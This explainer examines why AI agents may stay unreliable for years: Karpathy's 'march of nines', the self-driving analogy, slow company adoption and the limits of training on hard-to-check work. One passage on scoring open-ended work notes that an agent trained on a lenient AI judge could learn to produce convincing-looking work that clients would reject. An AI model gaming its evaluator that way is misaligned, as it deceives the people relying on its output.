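Agents could keep improving quickly and still be many years away from working alone. Sceptics give three main reasons. Each further cut in an agent's failure rate may take as much work as the last one did. Companies may change too slowly to make use of what agents can do. Training works best on tasks that a program can check, so agents may stay weak at other work. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a company might have no procedure for using an agent that makes hardly any mistakes.

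### The march of nines

Engineers often count dependability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described progress as a "march of nines", in which each nine takes the same amount of work (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*; AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI as able as a person across most kinds of work). Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He recalled that his team got through two or three nines in those five years and still had more to go.

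Suppose a shop's refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month and gets 90% of them right:

| Improvement | Mistakes a month | Mistakes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% | From 1,000 to 100 | 900 |
| 99% to 99.9% | From 100 to 10 | 90 |

If raising an agent's reliability from 99% to 99.9% takes the same amount of work as raising it from 90% to 99%, preventing each mistake in the second step takes ten times as much work as in the first. At Tesla's pace of one more nine every 20 to 30 months, the agent would take three to five years to go from 90% to 99.9%.

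The argument depends on the remaining failures having many separate causes, which engineers have to find and fix one at a time. At a shop that handles 10,000 requests a month, a fault that affects one request in ten turns up about 1,000 times, but one that affects one in 10,000 turns up only about once. The argument also applies only to jobs that need reliability well above 99%, such as driving.

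Rabanser and colleagues share Karpathy's view that each extra nine of reliability is equally hard to achieve. They leave open whether general methods such as reinforcement learning might make agents more dependable in every respect, or whether researchers might have to work on consistency, robustness and the other aspects of reliability separately. If a new model can remove hundreds of rare faults at once, the comparison with Tesla's engineers is too pessimistic.

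Progress can also be fast if each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. Each round of work cuts the failure rate by the same proportion, and the time it takes depends on how quickly developers can do it. METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of that time. If an agent's success curve is as steep as GPT-5's, its success rate on tasks of a fixed length rises from 90% to 99.9% after its time horizon doubles about 8.4 times. That would take two and a half years at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would take almost five years, about the same as Tesla's pace.

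However, METR has little data on success rates this close to 100%, and the estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape. That shape may change, since the estimated 50% horizon of agents at OpenAI grew much faster in 2026 than their 80% horizon. If that pattern continued, agents would take much longer to reach 99% and 99.9% success rates than METR's curve implies.

### How far self-driving cars are a guide

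Karpathy's intuition comes from the long delay between convincing demonstrations of self-driving cars and a product. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a paid driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. The length of the delay depends on which earlier event counts as the start.

| Starting point | Year | Years until Waymo's paid driverless service |
|---|---|---|
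| A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drives itself on roads | 1986 | 34 |
| Google starts the project that became Waymo | 2009 | 11 |
| Karpathy takes a faultless test ride around Palo Alto | About 2014 | About 6 |

The first widely shared demonstrations of language-model agents, such as AutoGPT, date from 2023. Counting from that year, the same three intervals would put dependable agents in 2057, 2034 or 2029. The history of self-driving cars shows that a good demonstration can come long before a product, but it doesn't establish how long the gap will be for agents.

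Karpathy would also object to ending the count in 2020. He told Patel that self-driving was "nowhere near done", because Waymo had few cars and its service was not yet economical. He also believed that remote staff helped the cars more than passengers realised, though he said he did not know the details of Waymo's system.

Agents should be faster to deploy than self-driving cars for several reasons, one of which is lighter safety regulation. In California, a company needs permits to carry paying passengers without a driver, but a shop needs no permit to let an agent issue refunds. Agents lose this advantage in fields such as medicine and aviation, where regulators must approve new systems.

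Agents also differ from driverless cars in hardware. Each additional car has to be built and fitted with sensors, and its software has to react within a fraction of a second. An agent can run on a much larger model in a data centre, and another copy costs little. When Patel raised this, Karpathy agreed that software was far easier to change and spread than anything physical. Patel also suggested that much of the decade had gone into teaching cars to recognise their surroundings and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations, which language models can already do to some extent. Karpathy was less convinced, because the models still had many gaps.

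The harm a single error can do matters most. Patel gave a figure of one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about seven years, for a human driver, and a driverless car's mistake can kill someone. A wrong refund for the $54.04 water bottle costs the shop only that amount. A hundred such mistakes a month would cost at most about $5,400, which the shop might accept in return for the clerks' time. An agent can also stop and ask a clerk when it is unsure, whereas a car on a motorway cannot simply wait for advice. Many agents could therefore be useful with one or two nines of reliability (90% or 99%).

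Karpathy replied that some software errors are as serious as car accidents. A careless change to a program could leak millions of people's social security numbers. Agents also work so quickly that rare mistakes can become frequent. If an agent made a severe mistake once in every million requests, the shop would have one about every eight years, but a thousand shops of the same size would together have ten a month. The self-driving comparison is therefore reasonable for agents that change live systems or move large sums, but poor for agents whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

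### Karpathy's later statements

Soon after the interview, Karpathy changed his mind about coding. In a February 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", although with "a number of asterisks". He thought the newer models wrote better code and could keep going through long tasks. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* calls this a dramatic reversal.

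Karpathy's reversal was smaller than it sounds. In October he had called the early agents "extremely impressive" and said that he used them every day. His ten-year estimate was for an agent that a company could hire like an employee or an intern, which he thought would need better computer use and the ability to keep learning on the job. Willison (2025), commenting on the interview, noted that this definition was more demanding than his own. The models of December 2025 made Karpathy's opinion of coding agents outdated within about two months, but their release did not settle when an agent could replace an employee. His ten-year estimate was also an informed guess, based on a general feeling from about 15 years in the field.

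Karpathy gave a talk to company founders in April 2026 and later published *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a version of the talk that an AI model wrote and he checked. He said he could no longer remember when he had last corrected an agent's code, but he still called agents fallible. In his own app, which adds pictures to restaurant menus, an agent had matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address. That fails whenever someone pays with one address and logs in with another, but it would pass any test that used the same address for both.

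Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to work on training its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He made all these statements before then, but any later comments on agents come from an employee of a company that sells them.

### Companies that change slowly

Even a sufficiently reliable agent would have to fit into a company. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and regard it as a transformative technology. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress. Their argument holds only if companies have to change their procedures, responsibilities and rules to get much benefit from AI, and if better models will not make those changes much faster.

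Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. They treat this as a problem to work on and ask, for instance, whether simulations could replace some tests. They have founded a research organisation to study such bottlenecks, which gives them a professional stake in the bottlenecks being important, but also good reason to look at them closely.

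Narayanan and Kapoor first made the case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. They also discussed the medical software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. They expected AI to take decades to spread through safety-critical fields.

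Faster progress in models, such as the good results on METR's tasks since GPT-5, does not by itself refute this view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, similarly warned readers not to adopt it merely because GPT-5 had disappointed them. Evidence against it would have to come from changes in how companies work, such as hospitals or banks handing important decisions to agents within a year or two of a suitable model's release. Surveys so far fit the view fairly well, since many companies have tried agents but far fewer rely on them.

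Slow adoption can also delay dependability. DEC's engineers learned that XCON's diagrams were unhelpful for incomplete orders only after a factory had used them. If companies keep agents in trials, developers will be slower to find faults that appear only in daily work.

Companies can avoid some reorganisation, but not all of it, by having agents use the tools that people already use. An agent that can read a screen can work in a shop's old order system, so the shop does not have to replace it first. But Karpathy found building his menu app easy compared with connecting it to services for payments, logins and web addresses, all designed for people clicking through settings pages. He wants suppliers to add plain-text instructions and interfaces that agents can use directly. Suppliers could do this much faster than a factory owner could move walls, but the shop would still have to decide who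 is responsible for a wrong refund.

Others reply that new companies can build their work around agents from the start. Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026*, the investment firm's account of the event where Karpathy spoke, reports that a Sequoia partner advised founders to exploit the gap between what models can do and what large companies have put into use. Sequoia profits when such founders succeed, so it has an interest in the gap being large. But the argument is plausible, because a shop that cannot reorganise its own refunds department could pay a new firm, run mostly by agents, to do the work.

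Even successful newcomers take time to replace older companies. If new firms had 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would need almost six years to reach half of it. New firms also face many of the same outside limits as older ones. For example, a drug company with no human managers would still have to run clinical trials.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will learn to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. If it does, many delays inside companies could disappear, because agents would redesign company procedures as well as follow them. Delays that depend on other people's consent would remain. Kapoor and colleagues point out, for example, that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

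### Work that is hard to check

Training improves models more at some kinds of work than at others. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy explains that a model can practise a task if developers can restart the task, run it many times and score each attempt automatically. He argues that older software automated tasks a programmer could specify, while current AI automates tasks a program can verify. For other tasks, developers have to rely on weaker methods, such as imitating examples, or hope that skills learned elsewhere carry over.

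Handling refunds in a simulated shop meets all three conditions. The developer can restore the database after each attempt, run thousands of conversations and compare the final records with the correct ones. A marketing campaign meets none of them, because the company cannot return its customers to how they were before they saw the advertisements, each attempt takes weeks, and sales may rise for other reasons. Karpathy expected creative and strategic work, and tasks that combine common sense with knowledge of a particular situation, to lag behind mathematics and programming.

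The conclusion that open-ended work will hold agents back for years also depends on assuming that skills carry over poorly from checkable tasks and that developers will not find good ways to score open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that agents wrote. In its November update, METR found a similar weakness when agents had to design useful evaluations.

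But agents can also improve quickly at tasks without an automatic test. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judges, have risen steeply with recent models. However, each project in the index has a client's brief and a finished product, so the index does not cover the most open-ended work.

The gap between agents' success rates on checkable and open-ended tasks can widen even while agents improve at both. If success rose from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 5% to 30% on open-ended ones, the gap would grow from 35 to 60 percentage points, even though success on open-ended tasks would be six times as high. For a buyer who needs open-ended work done, the 30% success rate matters more than the gap.

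Developers' priorities also explain some of the unevenness. In his April talk, Karpathy added that a model's strength at a task depends on how much attention developers gave it in training, how much data they had, how valuable the task was and how easy it is to check. He said GPT-4 may have got better at chess because its training data contained many more games. Some weak areas could therefore improve as soon as a developer decides to work on them.

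Developers can also make more open-ended work checkable by using a second model to score it, but the scores are only as good as that model's judgment. The Center for AI Safety's automatic judge, for example, accepted far more freelance work than people did. An agent trained on such a judge's scores could get better at producing work that looks convincing but that a client would reject.

Proofs are much stricter. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, from November 2026, describes how AI and the proof checker Lean are helping to automate proofs that software is correct, work that used to require specialists. For some programs, this could add many nines of reliability at once. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If nobody had specified that a customer may have two email addresses, the payment code in Karpathy's app could still have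 passed.

This argument is therefore weakest for tasks such as refunds and much stronger for work such as Epoch's research planning, where a large part of the job is judging whether the result is good.

### What the earlier waves can prove

Expert systems, scripted assistants and process-automation robots all fell short of expectations, but three cases are very little evidence that agents will too. Even if only 37% of promising automation technologies stalled, three picked at random would all have stalled about 5% of the time. These three cases alone can therefore rule out only the lowest failure rates.

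People remember these three waves partly because they disappointed, so they are not a random sample. Spreadsheets, databases and web search also automated office work and became dependable parts of ordinary business, and comparing agents with them would suggest a different lesson. Choosing the three earlier waves instead needs a reason other than how they turned out. One good reason is that their suppliers promised to take over tasks from employees, as agent suppliers do now.

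The causes of a stall matter more than the number of stalls. At OpenAI in the 2010s, Karpathy worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it almost never earned a reward it could learn from. He now thinks the project was far too early because it had no language model to build on. Anyone who concluded from its failure that agents could not use computers would have been proved wrong, though only after several years.

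Some of the obstacles that stopped the earlier waves are gone, such as the need for people to write a rule or script for every case, but others remain. Programs still encounter cases in daily use that their tests did not include, other companies still change the systems those programs depend on, and customers still want to reach a person when something unusual goes wrong. The earlier waves are useful for identifying specific problems to look for in agents, but not for predicting when agents will overcome them.

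Predictions about language-model agents also have a mixed record. Some may have been too pessimistic, including Karpathy's view of coding agents and Ryan Greenblatt's low forecast of how much AI would speed up its own development in 2026. Overly optimistic forecasts are just as easy to find, such as the 1985 sales forecasts for expert systems and the milestones in *AI 2027* that arrived late.

According to an AI-generated abstract, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) predicts that AI will keep failing at some routine tasks because of rare errors, and will remain unsuitable for work that needs very high assurance until at least 2029. The abstract also includes a forecast that AI's economic impact will be comparable to the internet's.
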